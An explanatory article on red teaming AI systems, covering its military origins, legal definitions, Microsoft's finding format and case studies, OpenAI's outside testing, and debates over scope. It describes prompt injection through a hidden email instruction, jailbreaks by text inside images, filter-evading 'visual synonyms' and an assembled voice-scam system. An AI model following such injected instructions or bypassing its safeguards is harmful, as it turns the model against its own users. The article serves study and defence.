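# Red teaming AI systems: searching for unsafe behaviour as an adversary would

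## What red teaming is and how it reached AI

Red teaming an AI system means trying to make it do harm, or looking for harm it already does without anyone intending it, on behalf of the people responsible for the system. The people who do this are called the red team, and they often use software to help. They ask questions, upload files, plant documents where the system will read them, and behave as a swindler or a confused customer might. They record what goes wrong and under what conditions. The developer can use this record, called a finding, to repair the system, restrict it or hold back its release.

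*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of the work of Microsoft's AI red team, illustrates the team's thinking about attacks with an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends the user a message with instructions for the assistant hidden inside it. When the assistant reads the message to summarise it, it follows those instructions and puts a malicious link in the summary. If the user clicks the link, it might install malware or steal private data. The scammer does not steal a password or exploit a programming error, so a search for ordinary software bugs could easily miss the problem. A red team would find it by trying the same attack before a real scammer does.

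### From the war game to computer security

The term "red teaming" goes back to *Kriegsspiel* (German for "war game"), a tabletop simulation that Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed for the Prussian army. Blue pieces represented the Prussian forces and red pieces the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) dates the army's adoption of the game to 1812. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used the same colours when it ran military simulations for the US government during the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States.

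Up to this point a red team was whoever played the other side. A second meaning grew out of intelligence failures. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts unanimously judged that Arab troop movements were no threat. Afterwards Israeli intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to argue against its colleagues' conclusions. The United States took a similar approach after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Defense Department formed red team units, the CIA created one called "Red Cell", and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in a plan before anyone acted on it. Majumdar and colleagues regard this critical thinking as the real core of red teaming, and think that much AI testing has lost it.

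Computer security had adopted red teaming earlier. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, began sending independent evaluators to attack classified systems as an intruder would. Organisations also hired specialists to do much the same work under an older name, "tiger teams". Over time, red teams began to test more than computers. They might try to get into the building or send staff a fake email to see who would give up a password, and they might also measure how long the defenders took to notice. The defenders, called the blue team, watch for attacks and fix the weaknesses those attacks expose. When the two teams work together, security specialists call it "purple teaming".

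Something of this division survives at Microsoft, where the AI red team only identifies risks and the product teams have to fix them.

### The arrival in AI

Microsoft formally established its AI red team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, from existing security groups. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team began with conventional security flaws and with evasion attacks on the machine learning models of the time, in which an attacker alters an input so that a classifier puts it in the wrong category. In 2021 it still worked mainly on application security. Microsoft released the AI-powered Bing Chat in February 2023, and from then on it connected language models to databases, outside sources and tools, and later let them take actions for users. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Harmful content had become a growing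 part of that work, alongside the older concerns of data theft and break-ins.

OpenAI took a different route and invited outside testers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates this to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Early testers found that "visual synonyms", roughly descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before deployment. For later models the company chose testers by subject, and most had expertise that a traditional security team would rarely need. GPT-4 required people who knew the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for DALL-E 3 experience of disinformation and of bias in images mattered more. Scientists helped to test whether the o1 models could develop protocols for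 biological experiments.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" in November 2022 unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red teaming exercise. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) places such public questioning of AI models alongside the growth of internal safety teams at the companies that build them. Public contests have continued since. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes one that the center studied with the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and several leading laboratories. Participants competed to develop new attacks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as working through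 emails, websites and code.

The term "red teaming" reached AI from several directions within a few years, and people use it for different activities. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of test prompts for large language models. Some treated red teaming as open exploration and others as a classification task, and their approach tended to vary with their professional training.

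### Models, systems and two kinds of attack

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. People rarely use one on its own; they use a system, which combines the model with its instructions, filters, data sources, tools, interface and hosting. Ahmad and colleagues make roughly the same distinction, and Microsoft's team uses it to sort its hundred-odd products, with models reached directly through a cloud service in one group and the copilots, plugins and apps built on models in the other. The email assistant shows why the distinction matters. The scammer can attack the model only once a developer connects it to a stream of messages that strangers can write.

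Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and an output that does so is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard glossary of attacks on machine learning, which it revised in March 2025. It classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", meaning an attack by the system's primary user (NIST, 2025).

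In prompt injection, the attacker can be a stranger to the user. The attacker puts instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page, a document or an email, and the system follows them as if the user had given them, often to the user's harm. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and also recognises a direct form, in which the user's own text overrides the application designer's instructions. Both forms work because the system combines trusted instructions and untrusted text into one input, and language models are poor at telling the two apart.

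### Official definitions and legal duties

US President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on 30 October, defines AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. Most later documents borrow this definition. According to the order, the work often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of it.

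A model can produce discriminatory output without anyone attacking it. In *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that security professionals usually use "red teaming" to mean imitating a real attack, whereas almost any structured testing could satisfy the order, with or without an adversary. The looser definition is useful because it lets a team count harm that ordinary people encounter by accident, but it also means that a company's report that it "red-teamed" a model gives the public little information about what it did.

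The order gave the term legal weight for a while. It mentions red-teaming eight times, by the count in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). It directed NIST to develop guidelines for the practice and used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president place demands on industry, to make developers of the most powerful systems report their safety test results to the government. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet for the order's first anniversary, records that companies had notified the Department of Commerce of their red-team results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. A replacement order three days later, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, gave officials 180 days to draw up a new AI action plan.

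NIST's glossary of March 2025, published two months after the order was revoked, still cites the order's 2023 definition and repeats it in shortened form: a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws that include undesirable behaviour and risks from misuse. It omits the controlled environment, the collaboration with developers and the example of discriminatory outputs. The order had described the first two only as "often" part of red teaming, so dropping them changes the emphasis more than the scope.

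On 9 November 2026, Hamin and four co-authors published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft of the next edition of the taxonomy that contains that glossary. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and is open for public comment until 18 December, according to NIST (2026). It uses "SI" where earlier editions had "AI", but only the label has changed. The White House now requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in official documents, as GovCIO Media noted in *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*.

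That article mainly covered a new executive order of June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the order as mainly about the cyber defence of government systems and closer coordination with the AI industry. Its framework for advanced models is voluntary, whereas the 2023 order required developers to report. Developers that take part may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out.

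Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing in order to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that this category includes any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers. The Act does not define "red teaming" and uses the phrase only as an example, in an annex on the technical documentation that providers must keep. Providers therefore have some freedom over who does the testing and how.

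The duty also applies only to the model. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model does not become subject to Article 55 merely by doing so, although many of its product's weaknesses, like the email assistant's, will come from what the company has connected to the model.

### Penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

People use "red teaming" loosely for almost any test of an AI system's safety, and three neighbouring practices are easy to confuse with it.

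Red teaming most closely resembles penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a particular computer system and report its technical flaws. AI red teams do this too. One of Microsoft's operations found that a video-processing application used an outdated software component, which might have let an attacker reach internal resources with a specially made video file. The flaw had nothing to do with the model, and any competent penetration tester could have found it. But success in a penetration test is fairly well defined as gaining access that the tester should not have had. That definition does not naturally cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to an authorised user.

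A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs. Because every model faces the same items, anyone can easily compare two models, or two versions of one. But someone must define the harm before writing the items. Ahmad and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation. Red teamers found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, without anyone intending it. Someone would have had to imagine that failure before writing a benchmark for it. Microsoft's team had the same problem with persuasion. Newer models seemed better at it than earlier chatbots, so the team built a trial system to see how a model might automate a phone scam.

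Because of this freedom, red teaming takes far more human effort than running a benchmark, and two teams that search in different places will produce findings that cannot be compared directly. In practice, each method helps improve the other. Once a red team has described a new failure, for example, developers can turn it into a benchmark by writing test items and running them automatically on every later version.

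This is also where the terms are most easily confused. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four well-known "red teaming datasets", among them AdvBench, with 500 adversarial strings, and HarmBench, with about 2,400 test cases sorted by a standard list of harms. A developer who runs such a collection against a new model and reports a percentage is benchmarking, whatever the collection is called, because the search for new failures ended when its makers published it. In a pilot evaluation called ARIA 0.1, NIST (2025) treated model testing, red teaming and field testing as separate kinds of test and then combined their results.

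An audit checks whether a system or an organisation meets criteria set by somebody else, such as a law, a technical standard or a company's published promises. The auditor then gives an opinion, which is worth something only if the auditor is independent. A red team needs no such criteria and does not judge compliance, and its members may work for the company whose product they are attacking. Using outside testers makes red teaming somewhat more like an audit. Ahmad and colleagues list independence among the reasons for inviting them, since it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. But in the campaigns they describe, OpenAI chose the testers and decided which version of the model the testers would see.

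## What a red team looks for besides bugs

A software bug is a mistake in a program, and the person who finds it can usually show others where it is. Much of what an AI red team reports is harder to locate. A chatbot can give a grieving person a cold or reckless answer even when all its code works as intended. Microsoft's red team records both kinds of problem in the same five-part format, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published along with five cases from the team's work.

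### The parts of a finding

The scheme begins with the *system*, which is whatever the team is testing end to end, whether a bare model or a finished application. The *actor* is the person the red team imitates, who could be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions.

Microsoft then describes what the actor does, using terms from computer security. A *tactic* is a broad stage of an attack, such as gathering information about the target. A *technique* is a method for getting through that stage, such as a jailbreak, and a *procedure* is the exact series of steps needed to repeat the attack. Where it can, the team matches tactics and techniques to two public catalogues from the research organisation MITRE. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI.

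The *weakness* is the flaw that lets the attack succeed, and the *impact* is the harm that follows. For the email assistant described earlier, the actor is the scammer and the technique is prompt injection. The weakness is the model's poor ability to tell instructions from data, and the impact is malware or stolen information. Real findings are often more complicated, since one attack may exploit several weaknesses and a single weakness may need several repairs.

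Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start their planning from it. A team that starts from a clever attack may demonstrate something that would never hurt anyone. Starting from the impact forces the team to ask what the system can do and where people use it. Their example is a single language model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another, where it can do far more damage.

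### Five cases from Microsoft

The table gives the actor, weakness and impact that Bullwinkel and colleagues recorded for each case, in slightly plainer words.

| System | Actor | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-processing application | Adversarial user | Server-side request forgery, a catalogued software flaw | Access beyond the user's permissions |
| Model that reads images and text | Adversarial user | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
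| Leading language model | Scammer | Insufficient safety training | Victim loses money or identity |
| Chatbot | Distressed user | Improper safety training | Harm to the user's mental health |
| Image generator | Average user | Model bias | Content that may reinforce gender stereotypes |

The video application described earlier had the one ordinary bug, a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests that the attacker could not make directly. The developers updated the outdated component and moved it into an isolated environment without network access, so that a similar flaw in future would do less damage.

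In the second case, the team tested whether a model that accepts pictures as well as text would help with illegal activities. It usually refused when the request came as text but often complied when the instructions appeared as writing inside a picture. No component had malfunctioned. The model read the picture correctly, as designed, but its training to refuse had not carried over well from text to pictures.

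The phone scam case is different because the model's output is only one part of what causes the harm. The team got a leading model to accept the goal of deceiving someone, then connected it to ordinary speech software so it could hold a spoken conversation. This showed that a scammer could assemble such a system from parts that were already available. The published case describes a working demonstration but reports no trial on unsuspecting people, so it is weak evidence about how many victims the system would fool.

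For the fourth case, the testers played people in distress in multi-turn conversations. One had lost a loved one, another wanted mental health advice, and a third said they intended to self-harm. The case study does not report how the chatbots did. The main product was a set of draft guidelines for judging replies, which the team was writing with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harms to the user by severity.

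Microsoft's form also fits this case awkwardly, because it uses terms made to describe intruders, not people who need help. The entry for the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, a label from the attack catalogues, although a person who tells a chatbot about depressive thoughts is not evading anything. Perhaps the label describes the tester, who was playing a part.

The last case concerned gender bias in an image generator. The team wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The team needed many pictures because a single one of a male boss and a female secretary is unobjectionable, but if nearly all 50 look like that, the generator has a bias. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four representative images but do not give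 the counts, so readers can't tell how large the bias was.

### Behaviour that nobody had listed

OpenAI's account of its outside testers is similar but less formal. Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for the work. Testers look for ways around existing defences, such as the "visual synonyms" that got past DALL-E 2's protections. They bring knowledge the company may lack, for instance of law, medicine or regional politics, or of laboratory work for the scientists who tested o1. Their independence makes the results easier to trust. They also discover risks that nobody had thought of, such as GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices.

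OpenAI gave the testers of GPT-4o an open-ended brief. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, its safety report on the model, the company asked them to explore what the model could do and assess new risks, as well as stress-test the defences. In the final phase, 65 testers used near-final versions through the voice mode of the iOS app, much as a customer would. The model sometimes imitated the user's voice, which OpenAI described as rare. In a clip that OpenAI released and the news site Futurism described, the model shouts "No!" for no apparent reason and then continues in a close copy of the user's voice.

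This broke no obvious rule. Deliberate voice cloning is useful for fraud and impersonation, but these users had not tried to clone anything. OpenAI decided, partly as a matter of good product behaviour, that the assistant should keep to its preset voices. It then built defences, and tests to detect any departure from those voices.

Ahmad and colleagues describe a regular step after a red-teaming campaign, in which the company sorts the examples by whether an existing policy covers them and, if so, whether they violate it. If no policy applies, the company has to write one or change the behaviour it wants from the model. A programmer fixing a bug seldom needs to do this, because the programmer usually already has some idea of what the program should have done.

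Red teams sometimes discover new abilities that do no harm at the time. GPT-4's red team found that the model could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a standard way of encoding data. OpenAI still had to work out whether this ability posed a risk, and it followed up by testing whether one model could encrypt or compress a passage so that another could recover it.

### Three things a harmful output leaves unknown

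Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a red team may find a prompt that draws an apparently harmful answer from a model without knowing how likely the prompt is to do so again, why it did so, or whether the answer really counts as harm. Traditional security flaws, by contrast, are usually reproducible, explainable and fairly easy to rate for severity, they write.

A red team also estimates how likely a failure is. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a dangerous answer on the next. Testers can repeat the prompt and count the failures, but rare ones take many attempts to find. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Users of a popular product could run into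 that failure every day.

How often a failure occurs can decide whether a company accepts a report of it. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme that pays outsiders to report safety problems in its products. To qualify, an attack in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent must work at least half the time. This makes it easier for staff to reproduce the attack, but one that works one time in five could still be well worth a criminal's effort.

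Microsoft's table of cases shows how hard it can be to explain why a failure happened. For the video application, the weakness is a specific flaw with its own number in a public catalogue, so a developer who looks it up will know roughly what to repair. For the other four cases, the entry is "model bias" or some version of inadequate safety training, which does little more than restate the symptom. A developer can't tell from this which other prompts would cause the same failure, or whether more training would remove the problem or only hide it from that one test.

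Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, link this opacity to the difficulty of repair. Programmers write source code for other people to read, and they can often fix a security flaw with a small change. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images that fool classifiers, but they have made little progress on fixing the problem. Sinha and colleagues also note that Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and that closed commercial software can be as opaque to an outside tester as any model. So the difference from bugs is one of degree, though it is usually large.

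The practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were repeatedly unsure whether an output counted as harm. Two of them could not decide whether a model that supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song had violated copyright. Another was unsure how to classify prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research. A fourth had asked a model whether long use of a mobile phone would affect his eyesight. The English answer was that it would inevitably ruin his vision, followed by a sarcastic remark about going blind now to save trouble later. The Chinese answer was that he should stop worrying and use the phone freely. Both answers are bad, but it is debatable which is worse and whether either belongs in a safety report.

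Microsoft's public rules for handling reports reflect this uncertainty. Microsoft rates the severity of security vulnerabilities in its AI systems. A prompt injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data is "Critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything and "Important" if the victim has to click on something. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of reports about content, including unfair treatment and encouragement of self-harm. It classifies them only as in or out of scope for investigation, and says the decision depends on context, such as how detailed the answer was and whether the information was already available. The company calls this an emerging area, so ratings may come later.

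### One answer, two readers

Harm is hardest to judge when the same answer is fine for one person and dangerous for another. If someone asks how to get out of credit card debt, a chatbot might recommend putting every spare dollar towards the balance. This is sensible for a person with a steady salary and some savings, but someone with irregular wages and no savings who follows it might be unable to pay the rent.

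In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much such differences matter. They collected answers to questions about health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of the time. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge then scored each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular client whose profile it was given.

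Without a client profile, the judge rated the answers "safe", at about 5 out of 7. For clients with low vulnerability, the score stayed there or rose slightly. For highly vulnerable clients, the score for the same answers fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". This happened with all three models and in both subjects. For clients with medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point on health advice and barely fell on finance.

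To test whether the problem goes away once users explain their circumstances, the researchers ran a second experiment in which the questions included one, three or five facts about the client. They chose five as an upper limit on what most people would volunteer. Scores for the models' answers to highly vulnerable clients rose, but only to a little under 4, about a point below the score that the judge gave without the profile.

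The exact scores may be unreliable because Kempermann and colleagues did not check their AI judge against human experts and used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each theme. The judge might also give an answer a lower score simply because the profile mentions debts and illnesses. The direction of the result is easier to believe, since a financial adviser who gave everyone the same advice would have the same problem.

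Identifying a harmful output, as distinct from a bug, can require knowing who the user is. A red team could know that a model gives the credit card advice every time, and have a good idea why: the user asked a general question and got a general answer. The team still couldn't say whether the system had failed until it knew who was asking.

The severity of ordinary flaws also depends on circumstances. Under Microsoft's rules, a flaw that lets an attacker copy a model is "Critical" if the model is confidential and "Low" if it is already public. But Microsoft knows which of its models are confidential, and it usually does not know which of its users are behind on the rent. The repairs also differ, because a new video component makes the application safer for everybody, while an answer rewritten for the most fragile reader could be less useful to the rest. A finding about harmful advice needs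 a fairly detailed entry under "actor", because "benign user" covers both the person the advice helps and the person it harms.

### The dispute over scope

Researchers disagree about whether all this should be called red teaming. Some want red teams to examine bias, distress and misinformation as well as break-ins and jailbreaks. Others worry that using the term so broadly will make it meaningless.

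Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teams should look for a broader range of harms. Because red teaming has military and security origins, they say, people tend to picture a threat as a hostile person trying to break something. Testers who think this way can miss harms that involve no attacker, such as a model reinforcing racial stereotypes. The paper cites research by Hofmann and others in which language models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that most safety research assumes an attacker, even though the same harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who asked an innocent question than when it reaches someone who worked hard to extract it.

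Majumdar and colleagues would widen the practice further by having red teams ask whether a system serves people's interests and whether it could work against them. They want red teams to start asking before anyone builds the system, and one of their questions for that stage is whether the problem needs AI at all.

Some evidence supports the worry about rigour. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six published exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Broad goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Organisers hoped that broad goals would lead testers to explore widely, but some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Specific examples were published for only half of the exercises. The paper accepts red teaming as a "big-tent idea" that can be useful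 inside a company, but argues that using it as a catch-all answer to regulators comes close to "security theater".

The looseness also causes trouble for researchers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which asks when the success rates of different attacks are comparable, concentrates on jailbreaks because the "overly broad sense" of red teaming made the argument hard to frame. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) favours large public exercises but concedes that the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". It says existing practice mainly aims for a full view of a system's "harm surface". That aim is reasonable, but a team pursuing it has no way of knowing when it has finished.

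Sinha and two others who wrote *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* later worked on *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which proposes a remedy. It would treat AI red teaming as a branch of the older cybersecurity practice, with an explicit threat model and rules that the testers and the organisation they test agree in advance. The paper draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. The cybersecurity papers routinely reported a preparatory stage before the attack, which none of the AI papers did, but they never reported an attack on an AI component.

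Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. People who hold this view want separate reporting centres and reward programmes for AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care which part of a system is AI and will take the easiest way in. That is a good answer for the email assistant but a poor one for the image generator, where there was no attacker.

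The companies have partly separated the two kinds of report. OpenAI's new programme runs beside its older one for security flaws and accepts some problems that would not count as security vulnerabilities, but it excludes general jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language. Google takes complaints about content through the feedback button in its products instead of its reward programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the button captures the user's context and the model version, which Google's staff need to diagnose the behaviour. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues" were outside the reward programme, although Google still encouraged researchers to report them. These rules determine who handles a report and who gets paid, but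 they do not show that either company considers the excluded harms unimportant.

The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Sinha and colleagues would keep distress in scope, but they ask teams that test for it to consult psychologists or sociologists and to protect testers from disturbing material. A broad scope can also allow precise tests. Microsoft's test for gender bias had no adversary, but it had a defined actor, fixed prompts, 50 repetitions and a count that another team could check. The distress case did not fully meet that standard because the guidelines for judging the replies were not yet final.

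Misinformation may be the hardest of the three to fit in. Microsoft's content rules cover false or misleading material "created with the intent to deceive", and their elections category also requires an intent to mislead. If a chatbot confidently gives an honest voter the wrong polling date, neither the chatbot nor the voter intends to mislead anyone. Microsoft could still take up a report of this error because the list is open-ended, but the wording shows how easily looking for an adversary can make intent part of the definition of a harm.

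Both sides want more outside expertise, but there seems to be little of it at present. All 22 practitioners in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had a background in computer science. A few had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming a language model.

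## Thinking like an adversary, and like an ordinary user

A tester's training and attitude both affect what they find. Suppose three people test the email assistant described earlier. The first has read about a gang that steals passwords from small firms, and tries what the gang would try with the tools and time it would have. The second has no particular criminal in mind and just wants to see what she can get the assistant to do. The third asks why the assistant reads messages from strangers at all, and whether the designers ever discussed it.

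Much of the early testing of chatbots was closer to open-ended curiosity than to imitating an attacker. Questioning the design resembles the work of intelligence units such as Israel's *Ipcha Mistabra*. Most teams mix these attitudes, but each leads to different tests.

### Testing out of curiosity

The fullest account of the curious testers comes from Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They began with the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

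These people had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six participants called it "prompt engineering" and four called it "red teaming", while others offered "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting". The researchers chose "red teaming" only after analysing the interviews, based on five characteristics they found.

The red teaming that Inie and colleagues studied is limit-seeking, in that people look for the point where a model's restrictions fail. One participant said that prompt engineering gets a model to do what you want, whereas red teaming gets it to do something you want "that its creators did not want". The activity is also non-malicious. Participants said they had no interest in doing harm, though Inie and colleagues concede that a criminal would probably not have admitted otherwise. The work is manual, with people writing the prompts themselves, and it is a team effort even among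 strangers, who copied and adapted each other's prompts from screenshots on social media. It also requires an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work. One participant compared it to hacking at something with a machete.

Asking whether the model's creators wanted a behaviour is a useful test for a jailbreak, because the model's refusals show roughly what they meant to forbid. This test works less well for GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices, because nobody at OpenAI had considered whether they wanted it. The test fails completely if the creators wanted the wrong thing.

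Inie and colleagues sorted what people did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, including switching to computer code, using fiction and role-play, and asking for the answer again. They expected many of these to be out of date by publication, and techniques to become outdated sooner than strategies. One participant wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022, but OpenAI was still paying for reports of it in 2026.

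The biggest change since the interviews is automation. Inie and colleagues chose to exclude automated attacks from their study, although some already existed. By January 2025, Microsoft's team had moved from fully manual probing to using PyRIT, its open-source toolkit, which can produce variations of a prompt, run whole attack conversations and score the replies. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, automatic scoring works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons science. They still rely on people to decide which risks matter and to recognise new kinds of harm. The interviews are therefore probably still a good guide to how people think up attacks, but not to how a professional team now spends its time.

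### Imitating a particular attacker

Sinha and colleagues think that red teams use their limited time poorly when they follow their curiosity. They want AI red teams to adopt threat-actor emulation, the cybersecurity practice of copying a particular attacker or type of attacker. The team writes a profile of the attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, based on threat intelligence (reports of what real attackers have done) and the system's own activity records. It then keeps its testing within the profile, updates the profile as new reports come in, and concentrates on weaknesses that are both damaging and likely to attract that attacker.

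Profiling the attacker changes what counts as a good result. Many researchers try to raise a jailbreak's success rate by a few percentage points. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that such work often ignores whether an attacker could get the same material from a web search. If so, the jailbreak gives the attacker almost nothing, however often it works. An attacker profile would reveal this early because it includes the other routes to the same goal.

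Emulation also forces the team to test the whole system. Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, as Sinha and colleagues point out, and suitable controls can make a system secure even when its parts are not. A tester who attacks only the model would miss failures caused by the combination and raise false alarms about weaknesses that the controls compensate for.

Profiles built on past attacks are less useful for new products, which may have no attackers to study yet. Sinha and colleagues allow speculative profiles as long as the team grounds them in reality. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on the team's judgement when there is the least evidence to guide it.

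### Questioning the design

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams should mainly ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions, rather than hunt for clever "gotcha" findings. They want mixed teams to answer this question together without assigning blame. Technical staff would look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulations, ethicists for clashes of values, and specialists in the field of use for effects on the people concerned.

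Majumdar and colleagues recommend that these teams work in seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team asks the people behind the project what the system must never do, which often reveals unstated assumptions. During maintenance, it might find that the monitoring software raises so many false alarms that staff have stopped paying attention. At retirement, it checks whether old backups still hold personal data and whether users will know where to go instead. These problems can arise without an attacker, and a jailbreak would not reveal them.

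The two papers are less opposed than this suggests. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend MITRE's attack catalogue, threat modelling and the shared reporting of flaws, all of which come from cybersecurity. They acknowledge that security methods may not transfer fully to systems that behave unpredictably and depend on their social setting. But they report no trial of their proposed framework, so we don't know how many extra problems it would find or how much meeting time it would take. Threat-actor emulation has a long track record in computer security, but much less of one with AI.

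For the email assistant, emulation would show whether a known kind of scammer could get a bad link into a summary. Questioning the design might lead the company to stop the assistant from putting any links in summaries, which would also help against scammers nobody has profiled.

### Real attackers and simple means

To imitate attackers, red teamers need to know what attackers do, and academic research can mislead them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, while researchers study sophisticated ones. A gradient measures how each small change to an input would shift a model's output. An attacker who can compute gradients can use them to adjust an image or text step by step until the model makes the desired mistake. Computing them normally requires full access to the model, which most commercial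 products don't give.

Part of their evidence comes from phishing, in which criminals build fake login pages to collect passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then asked a security company for data from a working phishing detector that used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and left them for human experts to sort. Most looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest, 100 pages according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, which showed signs of deliberate evasion. The criminals had cropped, covered or stretched company logos, and tricks like these have been around for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which reused the same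 100 pages, also mentions blurred logos and added background patterns.

However, the sample included only pages on which the detector was unsure. It would have missed a fake page if an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confident that the page was genuine. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this sort of limit. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

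Their explanation for the pattern is economic, which makes the finding more believable. An attacker will generally choose the working method that takes the least money and time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible, the winning team needed 320 attempts but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. The third-place team needed 608 but was the first to submit. A criminal might well prefer the faster method. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, from four leading security conferences, and found that none counted human effort among the resources required.

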